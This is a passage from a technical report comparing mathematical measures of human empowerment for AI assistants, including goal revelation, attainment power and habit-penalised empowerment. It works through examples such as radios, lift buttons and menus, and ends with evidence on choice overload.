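The middle inequality holds because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that realised directed information is the sum of goal revelation and the information that the actions carry once one knows the goal. The second term comes from noise, exploration and habit. At β = 0, it equals the whole realised directed information, and for a single choice it also equals the β = 0 value of information-penalised empowerment. At infinite β, it is zero, provided the person always breaks ties in the same way.

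On the drinks machine, realised information is 0.396 bits at every β, because the user presses each button half the time overall. Its content changes from pure noise at β = 0 to information about the goal at infinite β.

For the inequality on the left, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume that no outcome satisfies two goals and that the observer considers all N goals equally likely. The observer guesses that the person wanted whichever goal they attained. This guess is right at least as often as the average chance of attainment, which is at least 2^W/N. The error rate is therefore at most

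e = 1 − 2^W/N

A standard result called Fano's inequality then limits how uncertain an observer with that error rate can be. The floor on revelation is

B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. If e is higher than the error rate of random guessing, the floor is zero.

For a perfect chooser at the drinks machine, e is 0.2 at ζ = 1 and the floor is 0.278 bits. The whole chain is 0.278 ≤ 0.396 ≤ 0.396 ≤ 0.407. At β = 0, it is 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 0.396 ≤ 0.407. Attainment power is not part of the chain, so it can be 0.678 bits while the capacity is 0.407.

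One outcome can often satisfy several goals. For that case, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive another lower bound on revelation from how often people attain the goal they pursue and how often they would satisfy a goal by chance. If there are ten possible goals and the average outcome satisfies two, the chance rate is 20%. If people attain their goal 80% of the time, revelation is at least 1.2 bits. Both rates come from records of what people wanted and what happened, so calculating the bound doesn't require an estimate of β.

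### Nine bits of capacity and no attainable goal

The inequalities hold in only one direction. The measures tend to rise and fall together in random simulated environments, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case in which a large capacity is useless to the person.

A person stands in a hub with doors to four rooms and wants to enter one particular room. There is also a board with seven switches. The person has three moves, and an assistant decides whether the doors or the switches respond.

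If the switches respond, the person can flip one of seven switches or leave the board alone at each of the three steps. That makes 8³ = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. But the doors stay shut, so someone who wants to enter a room tries its door three times without effect, and goal revelation is zero. The sum inside attainment power is also zero, so attainment power is minus infinity.

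If the doors respond, the person can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third step, or stay in the hub, which gives 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits of empowerment. A person with a goal walks straight into the right room. Goal revelation is 2 bits, the most that four goals allow, and attainment power is also 2 bits.

| What responds | Standard empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining each goal |
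|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Doors | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

An assistant that maximises standard empowerment therefore shuts the doors. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that it does so whenever there are more switches than goals, and that the difference in empowerment grows without limit as the number of switches or moves increases.

Changing β does not help. While the doors are shut, every action is equally worthless for every goal, so the free-energy policy stays at the default and revelation is zero at every β. Information-penalised empowerment is higher with the switches than with the doors at both β = 0 and infinite β. If the default policy chooses evenly among all twelve actions (four doors, seven switches and waiting), the estimate at β = 0 is 7.85 bits with the switches and 3.35 bits with the doors. At infinite β, it is 9 bits with the switches and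 3.70 bits with the doors.

The result depends on the list of goals. If the person might want a particular pattern on the board, the switches are no longer useless. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues accept this, but argue that human goals are few and coarse compared with all the ways the world can vary, since people care whether a room is clean and not where each speck of dust lies. That seems right for most everyday environments, but the designers of an assistant then have to decide which differences could matter to someone. Standard empowerment avoids that decision by counting every difference.

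### An interface with swapped labels

High goal revelation does not guarantee attainment either. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider an interface with two goals that delivers what the person intended 90% of the time and otherwise ends in a failure that looks the same for both goals. An observer learns the goal completely unless the interface fails, so revelation is 0.9 bits.

Suppose somebody swaps the wiring and the person keeps using the interface as before. Every successful operation now delivers the wrong result. The observer can work out the goal just as well by reading each result as its opposite, so revelation remains 0.9 bits. The chance of attaining either goal drops from 90% to zero, and the attainment floor from 0.531 bits to zero. An assistant that maximises revelation therefore has no reason to prefer the working interface.

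The example assumes the person behaves the same way after the swap. In the free-energy model, a perfect chooser acts on the true chances of success, so they would press the other button and again succeed 90% of the time. The swap does harm only if the person has false beliefs about the wiring, and β describes how consistently people act on the values they assign to options, not whether those values are correct. Ortega and Braun also consider negative β. At minus infinity, the person always picks the worst option, which has the same effect as swapped labels when there are only two options.

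People usually notice when a button does the wrong thing, so the problem is more serious for a single irreversible choice than for a keyboard used every day. Reddy, Levine and Dragan pointed out a similar problem with scrambled key bindings and proposed a remedy that relies on users giving noisier commands through an unintuitive interface. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prefer to measure attainment directly, because that requires no assumption about how confusion affects commands.

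### Attainment power and empowerment for a perfect chooser

Heitzig and Potham prove that, for a fully rational person making a single choice, attainment power at ζ = 1 is at least as large as standard empowerment when each possible outcome counts as one goal.

Let m(s) be the highest probability of outcome s under any action, and let Z be the sum of m(s) over all outcomes. A perfect chooser attains each goal s with probability m(s), so attainment power is log₂ Z.

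Second, mutual information is the average divergence of each action's outcome distribution from the overall outcome distribution. Replacing the overall distribution with any other reference distribution can only increase this average. Heitzig and Potham use q(s) = m(s)/Z as the reference.

Third, for every action a,

Σ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a)/q(s)] = log₂ Z + Σ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a)/m(s)] ≤ log₂ Z

The inequality holds because p(s|a) is never larger than m(s), so the last sum cannot be positive. Mutual information is therefore at most log₂ Z for every policy, including the one that achieves the capacity.

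Communications engineers know the same formula as an upper bound on channel capacity. *Bounded Guaranteed Algorithms for Concave Impurity Minimization Via Maximum Likelihood* (2022) derives it differently and credits it to Boyd and Chiang. Heitzig and Potham only conjecture that similar inequalities hold for multi-step decisions.

For ζ above 1, attainment power can be smaller than standard empowerment, but it is at least as large as a modified empowerment that subtracts (ζ − 1) H(S|A) from the mutual information to penalise unpredictable results. Suppose each of two buttons delivers its intended result 60% of the time and the other result otherwise. Standard empowerment is then 0.03 bits. Attainment power for a perfect chooser is 0.26 bits at ζ = 1, but −0.47 bits at ζ = 2, the exponent that Heitzig and Potham recommend.

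At finite β, even the inequality for ζ = 1 can fail. The proof assumes that the person attains each goal with the best available probability m(s), but someone who sometimes picks the wrong action does worse. Their attainment power falls, while standard empowerment stays the same. In the reliable lift, the two are equal for a perfect chooser, so the inequality fails at every finite β if the passenger doesn't habitually favour any button. On the drinks machine, a perfect chooser's attainment power is well above empowerment, and the inequality holds until β drops to about 2.0.

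In Heitzig and Potham's own model of human behaviour, their 2025 proof requires both infinite β and a person who never acts on habit. If a passenger in the reliable lift presses a random button one time in five and otherwise chooses perfectly, they reach the floor they want 85% of the time. Their attainment power at ζ = 1 is then 1.77 bits, below the lift's capacity of 2 bits.

The table gives the general limits for a single choice under the free-energy policy, with the values for the drinks machine in brackets. These limits hold when habit does not depend on the goal and each outcome satisfies exactly one goal.

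| Estimate | At β = 0 | At infinite β |
|---|---|---|
| Information-penalised empowerment | The action-outcome information of the default policy, which can be the full capacity (0.396 bits) | Standard empowerment, if the default gives every action some probability (0.407 bits) |
| Goal revelation | Zero (0 bits) | The information that the outcome of the best action carries about the goal, at most standard empowerment (0.396 bits) |
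| Attainment power | What habit attains by luck: for k equally likely outcomes, zero at ζ = 1 and −log₂ k at ζ = 2 (0 and −0.786 bits) | At least standard empowerment at ζ = 1, higher or lower at ζ = 2 (0.678 and 0.444 bits) |

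## Empowerment with a cost for departing from habit

At β = 0, information-penalised empowerment equals the action-outcome information of a person's habits. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "on-policy empowerment" for action-outcome information under the policy an agent actually follows. At infinite β, information-penalised empowerment equals standard empowerment, provided that the default policy gives every action a nonzero probability. One state can rank above another at β = 0 and below it at infinite β, in which case their ranking reverses at some value in between.

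### One solution for each β

The estimate is the maximum of I(A; S) − (1/β) D(p‖p₀) over policies p. For a fixed channel, mutual information is concave in p and the divergence is strictly convex, so the objective is strictly concave. Exactly one policy therefore maximizes it for each positive, finite β.

Standard empowerment has a unique value too, but several policies may achieve it. If two lift buttons lead to the same floor, how a policy divides presses between them doesn't affect empowerment. With the penalty, the best policy uses the two buttons in the same ratio as the default policy.

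The estimate never falls as β rises. For any fixed policy, a higher β reduces the penalty and leaves the information unchanged, so no policy's score can fall, and neither can the highest score. The best policy also shifts as β changes, but near a maximum a small shift has no first-order effect on the score. The slope therefore comes only from the 1/β in the formula:

dE/dβ = D(p‖p₀)/β², where p is the best policy at that β

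The slope of the estimate with respect to β is zero when the best policy is the default itself, as it is for the passenger who presses lift buttons at random. Otherwise the estimate rises with β. The best policy's divergence from the default also grows with β, but it stays bounded if the default gives every action some probability, so at large β the slope shrinks roughly as 1/β².

### Finding the best policy

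Let d(a) be the divergence of action a's outcomes from the average outcomes under the policy:

d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log [p(s|a)/p(s)]

An action with a high d(a) has distinctive results. The derivative of mutual information with respect to p(a) is d(a) plus a constant that is the same for every action, as He, Saunderson and Fawzi (2023), in *A Bregman Proximal Perspective on Classical and Quantum Blahut-Arimoto Algorithms*, note. Maximising the objective as in the free-energy model, with a multiplier ν that also absorbs the constants, gives

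d(a) − (1/β) log [p(a)/p₀(a)] − ν = 0

and therefore

p(a) = p₀(a) exp(β d(a)) / Z

with d(a) in natural-log units. This is the free-energy policy with distinctiveness in the place of value. Substituting it back into the objective gives (1/β) log Z, again as in the free-energy model.

The distinctiveness d(a) depends on how often the person chooses a, unlike the value of taking the train to an interview, which doesn't depend on how often the commuter takes it. The more often the person chooses a, the more the average outcome resembles the results of a, and the less distinctive a becomes. Since p therefore appears on both sides of the equation, one generally has to solve it iteratively.

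An alternating algorithm follows from treating mutual information as a guessing problem. An observer sees the outcome and assigns probabilities to the actions that might have caused it. For a given policy, Bayes' rule gives the best guesses. For given guesses, the best policy has a simple formula. Alternating between the two can never lower the objective, and combining them into one update gives

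new p(a) ∝ p₀(a)^(1/(1+β)) × [p(a) exp(d(a))]^(β/(1+β))

The expression in square brackets is the ordinary Blahut–Arimoto update. The new policy is a weighted geometric mean of that update and the default policy, with all the weight on the default at β = 0 and none as β goes to infinity.

Leibfried and colleagues prove that a similar pair of steps converges when an agent maximises empowerment plus a reward. Their proof does not directly cover a cost for departing from habit, because that cost depends on the policy's own probabilities and so is not a reward in their sense. He and colleagues' results for Blahut–Arimoto algorithms do apply. For standard empowerment, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k steps. With the cost for departing from habit, it shrinks by a factor of β/(1+β) at every step, so reducing it a thousandfold takes 10 steps at β = 1 and 52 at β = 7.

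The ordinary algorithm also penalises changes to the policy. *Méthode du point proximal* (2010) interprets each of its steps as a trade-off between information and divergence from the previous policy, with the weight fixed at 1. But this reference policy changes at every step, so the final result does not depend on the starting policy. In the penalised version, the reference is always the person's default policy.

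### A closed form for certain outcomes

When every action has one certain result and no two actions share a result, the equation has an exact solution. An action's outcome then occurs exactly as often as the person takes the action, so d(a) = −log p(a). Putting this into the equation for the best policy gives

p(a) ∝ p₀(a)^(1/(1+β))

The exponent is 1 at β = 0 and falls towards zero as β grows, which evens out the probabilities. The passenger who goes to the third floor 70% of the time, and to each of the others 10% of the time, has a best policy that goes there 47% of the time at β = 1, 35% at β = 3 and 25% at infinity. (This policy only scores the state and is not a prediction.)

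Substituting the policy into the objective gives

E(β) = ((1+β)/β) log₂ Σ p₀(a)^(1/(1+β))

This is the Rényi entropy of the default policy, of order 1/(1+β). Alfréd Rényi introduced a family of entropies with an adjustable order α:

H_α = (1/(1−α)) log₂ Σ p₀(a)^α

Rényi entropy approaches Shannon entropy as its order α approaches 1. Shayevitz (2010), in *A Note on a Characterization of Rényi Measures*, proves a general version of the result: for α below 1, the Rényi entropy of a distribution is the maximum, over all distributions, of Shannon entropy minus α/(1−α) times the divergence from the original distribution. With α = 1/(1+β), that multiplier is 1/β.

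The estimate therefore rises from the Shannon entropy of the person's habits at β = 0 to the logarithm of the number of options they ever use as β approaches infinity. For the passenger, these limits are 1.36 and 2 bits, and the estimate is 1.67 bits at β = 1 and 1.84 bits at β = 3.

A result from data compression helps explain why rare options count for more as β rises. Suppose we give each option a binary code, short for common options and long for rare ones, and then compute an average code length that gives long codes exponentially more weight. β sets how much extra weight they get. Shayevitz shows that the lowest achievable average is within one bit of the Rényi entropy.

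If several actions lead to the same result, the formula still works if we use the default probabilities of the results instead of those of the actions. For a person who makes five random moves on the open grid, the estimate at β = 1 is 5.41 bits, between limits of 5.07 and 5.93.

### A rank reversal caused by habit

Suppose an assistant can give somebody one of two radios. Radio X has four buttons, each for a different station, and its owner uses them equally often. Radio Y has eight buttons, each for a different station, but its owner presses one 90% of the time and the other seven share the remaining 10%. The figures below are calculated from the definitions, not measured in an experiment.

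| β | Estimate for X, in bits | Estimate for Y, in bits | Favourite button's share in the best policy for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.75 | 90% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.67 | 53% |
| 1.65 | 2 | 2.00 | 41% |
| 3 | 2 | 2.35 | 29% |
| 7 | 2 | 2.69 | 19% |
| Infinity | 2 | 3 | 12.5% |

X stays at 2 bits because the default already spreads the presses evenly, so no departure from it could add information. Y overtakes X near β = 1.65. An assistant that maximises the estimate would choose X below that value and Y above it, whereas one that maximises standard empowerment would always choose Y.

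At β = 3, the best policy for Y carries 2.87 bits of information and departs from habit by 1.55 bits. The penalty for that departure is a third of 1.55, or 0.52 bits, which leaves 2.35 bits.

The crossing point depends heavily on how rarely the person presses the neglected buttons. If those seven buttons share 1% of the presses instead of 10%, Y overtakes X only at about β = 4.45. An assistant with the right β could therefore still choose the wrong radio if it estimates the person's habits poorly.

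The order can also reverse twice. If X has twelve more buttons, each with its own station, and its owner presses each of them once in a trillion times, Y still overtakes X near β = 1.65 and leads by 2.35 bits to 2.01 at β = 3. But X moves ahead again near β = 18, and at infinite β it has 4 bits to Y's 3. If the owner never pressed the extra buttons, X would stay at 2 bits. No realistic amount of data could distinguish a probability of one in a trillion from zero, yet that difference doubles X's estimate at infinite β. Estimates at very large β are therefore a poor guide to what someone who acts mostly from habit can do.

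The more basic objection is that a lopsided default need not be a limitation. The owner of Y may listen to one station most of the time because it is the best, and may switch easily whenever something better is on. The estimate is the same for this person as for somebody who presses the same button absent-mindedly and misses programmes they would have enjoyed. In this example, a low β makes the estimate higher when people's existing habits are more varied, and that variety is a questionable proxy for control.

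### Why this β has no units

The free-energy β and its reference range depend on the scale of value. In information-penalised empowerment, both the empowerment and the penalty are measured in bits, so β is a pure number and stays the same if both are converted to another unit of information. The formula values all outcomes equally, so there are no errors from which to estimate β, which is how Heitzig and Potham derived their range. The crossing at 1.65 can't be compared with the reference range because the two β values measure different things.

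A comparison would require a value for influence. If one bit of influence is worth v to the person, on the scale where attaining a goal is worth 1, then a free-energy β corresponds to vβ/0.693 in the penalised formula. Someone at the bottom of the reference range would reach the crossing between the radios if v were 0.38, and someone at the top would reach it if v were 0.16. But the definition of empowerment does not fix v, which could easily differ between a radio and a wheelchair.

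The letter β is also confusing in the closest published formula, where standard empowerment corresponds to β = 1, not infinity. The formula comes from *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, in which Mohamed and Rezende (2015) train neural networks to estimate empowerment directly from images. They use an inverse temperature to limit the entropy of the actions, which can otherwise grow without bound in some continuous models.

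When the default is uniform, a value of β in information-penalised empowerment corresponds to β/(1+β) in the other formula, and the two objectives then differ only by a constant. Values of β from zero to infinity therefore map to values between 0 and 1. Values above 1 in the other formula favour less varied actions than standard empowerment does, and they have no counterpart in information-penalised empowerment.

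### Impoverished empowerment

Another way to model limited agents is to restrict how many action sequences they can remember. In *Impoverished Empowerment*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv argue that standard empowerment assumes an agent can explore everything its environment offers, which they find implausible for a biological organism. Their agent can examine every short sequence of actions but can store only a few of them. A limit of 2 bits allows four sequences, and 4 bits allows sixteen.

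The agent can move in four directions on a grid with walls. The procedure first computes standard empowerment over all action sequences of a given length. It then groups sequences with similar outcomes using the information bottleneck, a method of compressing data while keeping what matters for some purpose. Finally, it keeps the most typical sequence from each group.

With three steps, the agent has 64 sequences but can reach only 16 squares. Under a limit of 4 bits, the procedure kept one route to each square, so the agent lost no empowerment. Under a limit of 3.58 bits, or twelve sequences, the procedure dropped the four squares that the agent could reach in the most ways. With six steps and a limit of 2 bits, it kept four of the 4,096 sequences, and in typical runs each led to a square that no other sequence could reach.

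A preference for hard-to-reach squares is almost the opposite of a preference for habit. If the default policy takes random steps, it most often reaches the squares with many routes to them. Information-penalised empowerment gives those squares more weight than the others at every finite β, while the memory limit discards them first.

Noise changed which action sequences the agent kept. In a world of four rooms, with four steps and a limit of 2 bits, the selected sequences did not always lead to different rooms. When the researchers gave each action a 5% chance of being replaced by a random one, the selected sequences ended further apart, because a random action could otherwise take the agent to the endpoint of a different sequence. Several sequences also included a push against a wall while passing through a doorway. Salge and colleagues consider a little noise useful because widely separated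 endpoints offer a broader range of behaviour.

The memory limit also makes long plans feasible to search. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv built 15-step sequences in three rounds of five steps, keeping sixteen sequences after each round. This reduced the search from about a billion sequences to 33,792. The remaining sequences led far out in all four compass directions and to more than half of eight further corner points.

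These findings come from a few illustrated runs on small grids, and Anthony and colleagues say that they gave up using empowerment to score states in order to select useful actions. Their study therefore contains no rankings to compare with those of the two radios. (A later paper, *General self-motivation and strategy identification*, returns to scoring future states, with a player of Sokoban and Pac-Man that groups its action sequences into strategies.)

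One can still work out how such a limit would rank the radios. If outcomes are certain and the person can keep 2^B options, their influence is the smaller of B bits and the base-2 logarithm of the number of available stations. At a limit of 2 bits, X and Y tie. At 3 bits, the person has 3 bits of influence with Y and 2 with X. Y never ranks below X, because the limit doesn't depend on which buttons the person usually presses.

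The two limits differ because one applies to the number of options and the other to the distance from habit, not because one is hard and the other gradual. A hard cap on divergence from the default would also produce a reversal. With no departure allowed, X has 2 bits and Y has 0.75, but a cap of 0.38 bits is enough to make them equal.

A limit on the number of options can also reverse a ranking when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one device has two perfectly reliable buttons and another has eight less reliable ones. Each of the eight buttons produces its own result 80% of the time and otherwise produces one of the other seven results at random. Without a limit, the larger device has a capacity of 1.72 bits and the smaller one has 1 bit. If the person can remember only two buttons, the larger device's capacity falls to 0.65 bits, while the smaller one's stays at 1 bit.

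*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) restricts the options by how much of a budget they use, instead of by their number. Each action uses up some of the budget, and "feasible empowerment" is the capacity over only those sequences that fit within the agent's starting budget. These sequences carry no penalty, however unusual they are. This suits limits such as fuel or money, where an agent either has enough or does not. It rarely suits habit, since people can usually do something unfamiliar if they make the effort.

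## Choosing from a menu: when more options rank lower

The ranking of the two radios reversed because their owners had different habits. A ranking can also reverse without habits, because people make more mistakes on longer menus. The simplest case is a menu of k options, each certain to achieve a different goal. The person has one of these k goals, and their default policy gives every option the same probability.

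Heitzig and Potham use this case to argue that their assistant would avoid overwhelming people, and they give a formula for the best menu length. Apart from that formula, the results below for particular menu lengths were calculated from the definitions for this report.

### Attainment power and the best length

One option is right and the rest are worthless, as in the earlier calculation of error rates, so the person picks the right one with probability

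c = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

Every goal on the menu is equally attainable, and goals that are not on it add nothing to the sum. Attainment power is therefore

W = log₂(k × c^ζ) = log₂ k + ζ log₂ c

(Both of Heitzig and Potham's papers also print the exponent ζ in the line for c itself. That is a slip, and their formula for W is correct.)

A longer menu raises log₂ k and lowers log₂ c. Treating k as a continuous number and setting the derivative of W to zero gives

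1/k = ζ / (e^β + k − 1), and hence k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

| β | Best length at ζ = 1.5 | Best length at ζ = 2 | Best length at ζ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 38 | 19 | 10 |
| 5 | 295 | 147 | 74 |
| 7 | 2,191 | 1,096 | 548 |

At ζ = 2, the best menu length grows from 19 options to 1,096 across the reference range. The formula therefore gives a designer little guidance without a fairly precise estimate of β.

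At the best menu length, c is close to (ζ − 1)/ζ, so at ζ = 2 a person picks the wrong option almost half the time, whatever their β. They are right 53% of the time with 19 options and β = 3, and 50% of the time with 1,096 options and β = 7. Heitzig and Potham describe the result as a large but not overwhelming number of options, though many people would call such a menu overwhelming. A designer who wanted people to be right 95% of the time would need ζ ≈ 20, which gives a menu of eight options at β = 5.

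At low β, the highest-scoring menu can have a single option. Such a menu leaves no room for mistakes, so its attainment power is zero bits at every β. At ζ = 2, a menu of k options scores above zero only if e^β is greater than 1 + √k. This requires a β above 1.10 for four options, 2.20 for 64, and 3.49 for 1,000. For a person with β = 3, a choice among 1,000 options therefore ranks below having no choice. Below β = 0.88, even a menu of two options ranks below a single option, and the assistant would impose an option without knowing what the person wants.

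### Choosing a length when β is uncertain

Small errors in menu length matter little. At ζ = 2, a menu twice or half the optimal length loses 0.17 bits, and one ten times too long or too short loses 1.6 bits. These losses barely depend on β.

A bad estimate of β can produce much larger errors. If designers assume β = 7 for someone whose β is 3, they offer 1,096 options and the person picks the right one 1.8% of the time. If they assume 3 for someone whose β is 7, they offer 19 options and the person picks the right one 98% of the time. Both mistakes lose about 3.9 bits of attainment power, but the person with the long menu hardly ever gets what they want. I think that is a reason to err on the side of a shorter menu, although it doesn't come from the formula.

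If an assistant averages over the reference range, as Heitzig and Potham suggest, and treats every β in it as equally likely, the person's average chance of success is

¼ ln[(e⁷ + k − 1)/(e³ + k − 1)]

Replacing c with this average at ζ = 2 gives a best menu length of about 316, more than twice the best length at the midpoint, β = 5. A person with β = 3 would pick correctly from those 316 options only 6% of the time. Averaging favours long menus here because people with a high β gain so many attainable goals from them.

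### Where two menus cross

For two menus of k₁ and k₂ options at ζ = 2, setting the two values of W equal and taking square roots gives

√k₁ / (e^β + k₁ − 1) = √k₂ / (e^β + k₂ − 1)

This has one solution:

e^β = 1 + √(k₁ × k₂)

The shorter menu has more attainment power below the β at which the two menus cross, and the longer one has more above it. Menus of 2 and 10 options cross at β ≈ 1.70, menus of 4 and 64 at β ≈ 2.83, and menus of 10 and 1,000 at β ≈ 4.62. The crossing for 10 and 1,000 options is well inside the reference range, and the crossing for 4 and 64 is just below it.

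At β = 2.83, the person picks correctly from four options 85% of the time and from 64 options 21% of the time. With ζ = 2, the two menus have equal attainment power. They would instead be equal at β ≈ 2.11 with ζ = 1.5, and at β ≈ 3.60 with ζ = 3. Since ζ expresses a preference for reliability, measuring human behaviour cannot settle which of these β values is right.

If the person presses a random button one time in five and otherwise follows the logit rule, as in Heitzig and Potham's model of people, the crossing moves only slightly, from 2.83 to 2.92.

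### Goal revelation on the same menus

Suppose an observer knows that the person wants one of the k things on the menu, with equal probability, and sees which one they pick. Before the pick, the observer's uncertainty is log₂ k bits. By symmetry, every option is also picked equally often overall, so goal revelation equals log₂ k minus the entropy of the person's choice for a given goal. That entropy is log₂(e^β + k − 1) − c log₂(e^β), which gives

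R = log₂[k / (e^β + k − 1)] + e^β log₂(e^β) / (e^β + k − 1)

The table compares the menus of 4 and 64, with attainment power at ζ = 2 and both estimates in bits.

| β | Right pick from 4 | Right pick from 64 | Attainment power, 4 | Attainment power, 64 | Goal revelation, 4 | Goal revelation, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 4% | −0.15 | −3.19 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 71% | 10% | 1.02 | −0.50 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
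| 3 | 87% | 24% | 1.60 | 1.90 | 1.24 | 0.67 |
| 3.5 | 92% | 34% | 1.75 | 2.93 | 1.46 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 98% | 70% | 1.94 | 4.98 | 1.83 | 3.34 |
| 7 | 99.7% | 95% | 1.99 | 5.84 | 1.97 | 5.37 |

Goal revelation is higher for the four-option menu than for the 64-option menu until β ≈ 3.84. When β is between 2.83 and 3.84, an assistant that maximises attainment power would offer 64 options, while one that maximises goal revelation would offer four. Most of that interval lies inside the reference range.

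Goal revelation also has a best menu length, at

k = (e^β − 1)² / [(β − 1)e^β + 1]

This comes to about 9 options at β = 3, 37 at β = 5 and 182 at β = 7, all well below the menu lengths that maximise attainment power at ζ = 2. The number never falls below two, because an observer learns nothing from watching someone choose the only option.

These results depend on the observer knowing that the person wants something on the menu. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the same list of possible goals when they compare two policies for an assistant. If the person might want any of 64 things and the assistant offers only four of them, a person who wants one of the other 60 picks at random, so their choice carries no information about the goal. Goal revelation for the short menu then falls to a sixteenth of the values in the table and cannot exceed 0.125 bits, even for a perfect chooser. The menu of 64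 now has more goal revelation at every β above zero, so the reversal disappears. Attainment power does not change, because unattainable goals contribute nothing to it.

### Estimates that never reverse

Standard empowerment is log₂ k at every β, which is 2 bits for the short menu and 6 bits for the long one. Information-penalised empowerment has the same values here because the default is even, as it was for radio X.

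Attainment power at ζ = 1 does depend on β, but the longer menu always scores higher. It equals

log₂[k e^β / (e^β + k − 1)]

which increases with k whenever β is above zero. As the menu grows, it approaches a cap of log₂(e^β), or β/ln 2 bits. The cap is 4.3 bits at β = 3 and 10.1 bits at β = 7. Going from 64 to 1,000 options at β = 3 adds only 0.35 bits, compared with 3.97 bits of standard empowerment.

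The random search that Ortega and colleagues describe explains the cap. The average number of options that come to mind before the person accepts one is k e^β/(e^β + k − 1), the expression inside the logarithm above. At β = 3, this average is about 15 for a menu of 64 and never exceeds about 20, however long the menu is, because by then the person has usually accepted a wrong option.

At ζ = 1, menus are ranked by the average chance that the person gets what they want, assuming they are equally likely to want any of 64 things. At β = 2, that chance is 4.4% with a menu of four, which usually leaves out the thing they want. It is 10.5% with a menu of all 64, even though the person makes many more mistakes. In this model, lengthening the menu always raises the average chance of success. Long menus rank lower at ζ = 2 only because that exponent gives more weight to a few dependable options than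 to many uncertain ones.

That weakens the claim that a long menu disempowers people with limited rationality. Someone who values reliability for its own sake, perhaps because they can plan around it, has a reason to accept ranking the longer menu lower, but someone who cares only about how often people get what they want does not. The argument for a short menu is stronger when the assistant knows which goals are common, because it can then leave out options that hardly anyone wants.

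### If β changes with the length of the menu

All the crossings so far are for a person whose β is the same with four options as with 64. People may instead have a fixed information budget. On these menus, the number of bits a person uses is log₂ k minus the entropy of their choice, which is also the formula for goal revelation when the observer knows that the goal is on the menu.

With a budget of 2 bits, a person can choose perfectly from four options, which gives an attainment power of 2 bits. With 64 options, they pick correctly 50% of the time and have an attainment power of 3.99 bits at ζ = 2. The long menu therefore ranks higher. This behavior requires an infinite β on the short menu and a β of about 4.14 on the long one.

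A fixed budget can still reverse the ranking, but only for people who choose very poorly. The menus of 4 and 64 options swap ranks at a budget of about a quarter of a bit, which lets the person pick correctly from four options only 52% of the time. With a constant β, they swap ranks at 85% accuracy on four options.

There is also no best menu length under a fixed information budget. With 2 bits and 1,000 options, the person is right 29% of the time, and attainment power at ζ = 2 is 6.4 bits. Attainment power keeps rising as the menu grows further, because the added goals outweigh the slow fall in the chance of success. It also keeps rising if people make mistakes at a fixed rate, say 5%, however many options they have. Heitzig and Potham's formula has a best length because the logit rule gives every extra wrong option its own share of mistakes.

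β could also fall as the menu grows, which would favour short menus. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, consider this plausible because working out the value of each option takes effort. A small fall can be enough. At β = 3.5, the menu of 64 leads by 1.2 bits at ζ = 2, but it loses that lead if the person's β drops to 2.93 when they face the longer menu.

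An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by telling people what to look for and counting how often they pick it correctly from menus of 4 and 64 options. Someone who is right 85% of the time with 4 options should be right 21% of the time with 64 if β is constant, and 34% if the budget is constant. A result below 21% would mean that β falls as the menu grows. The experiments on policy complexity do not test this, because their participants always chose among three keys.

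### A planner who designs menus

Manski and Sheshinski study a government that decides which options a population may choose from, aiming to maximise average welfare. In one version of the model, people choose by the logit rule, and the model's measure of rationality plays the same role as β.

For any menu, average welfare provably cannot fall as β rises. If people have the same preferences, the rate of increase equals the variance of the value they get from their choices. So when everyone chooses at random, a small increase in β helps most where the options differ most in value.

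Changing the menu is harder to evaluate. Removing an option helps the people who like it least, because they can no longer pick it by mistake, and hurts those who like it best. It can help or hurt people who rank it in the middle. If choices are unrelated to preferences, the government does at least as well by mandating the option with the highest average value as by offering a menu. Similarly, a single imposed option maximises attainment power at low β, but the government in their model knows what the population wants and can pick the option accordingly.

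Manski and Sheshinski also find that the best menu need not grow steadily as people become more rational, and that the ranking of two menus can reverse more than once. In Heitzig and Potham's model with ζ = 2, the ranking reverses only once, because every option is either perfect or worthless for a given goal. Options of intermediate value allow a second reversal.

For example, suppose 98 of every 100 users of a travel app want to reach the airport on time and the other two want to reach a hospital. The app lists an express train that always reaches the airport on time and a tram that goes to neither place. The app's designers could add a bus that reaches the airport on time on 60% of trips and is the only way to get to the hospital.

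| β | Average success without the bus | Average success with the bus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 53% |
| 3 | 93% | 87% |
| Infinity | 98% | 100% |

At β = 0, people choose at random, so adding the bus helps because it is better than the tram. At moderate β, adding it hurts because too many people take it instead of the express train. At very high β, it helps again because nobody picks it by mistake and the two people going to the hospital benefit. The ranking reverses near β = 0.52 and again near β = 7.3, so a designer who tested only very low and very high values of β would wrongly conclude that adding the bus always helps.

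Manski and Sheshinski warn that planners rarely know enough about people's preferences and mistakes to choose the best menu. The same warning applies to an assistant that uses an assumed β to decide how many options to offer.

### Evidence on choice overload

Psychologists and marketing researchers have tested whether people can have too many options. In the best-known experiment, by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, shoppers at a grocery store passed a tasting table with either six or 24 jams. Of those who saw six, 30% later bought a jam, compared with 3% of those who saw 24.

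In *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined 63 conditions from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found that having more options had an average effect of virtually zero, with considerable variation between studies. A repeat of the jam experiment in a German supermarket found no harm from the larger selection, and neither did a repeat of a similar experiment with chocolates.

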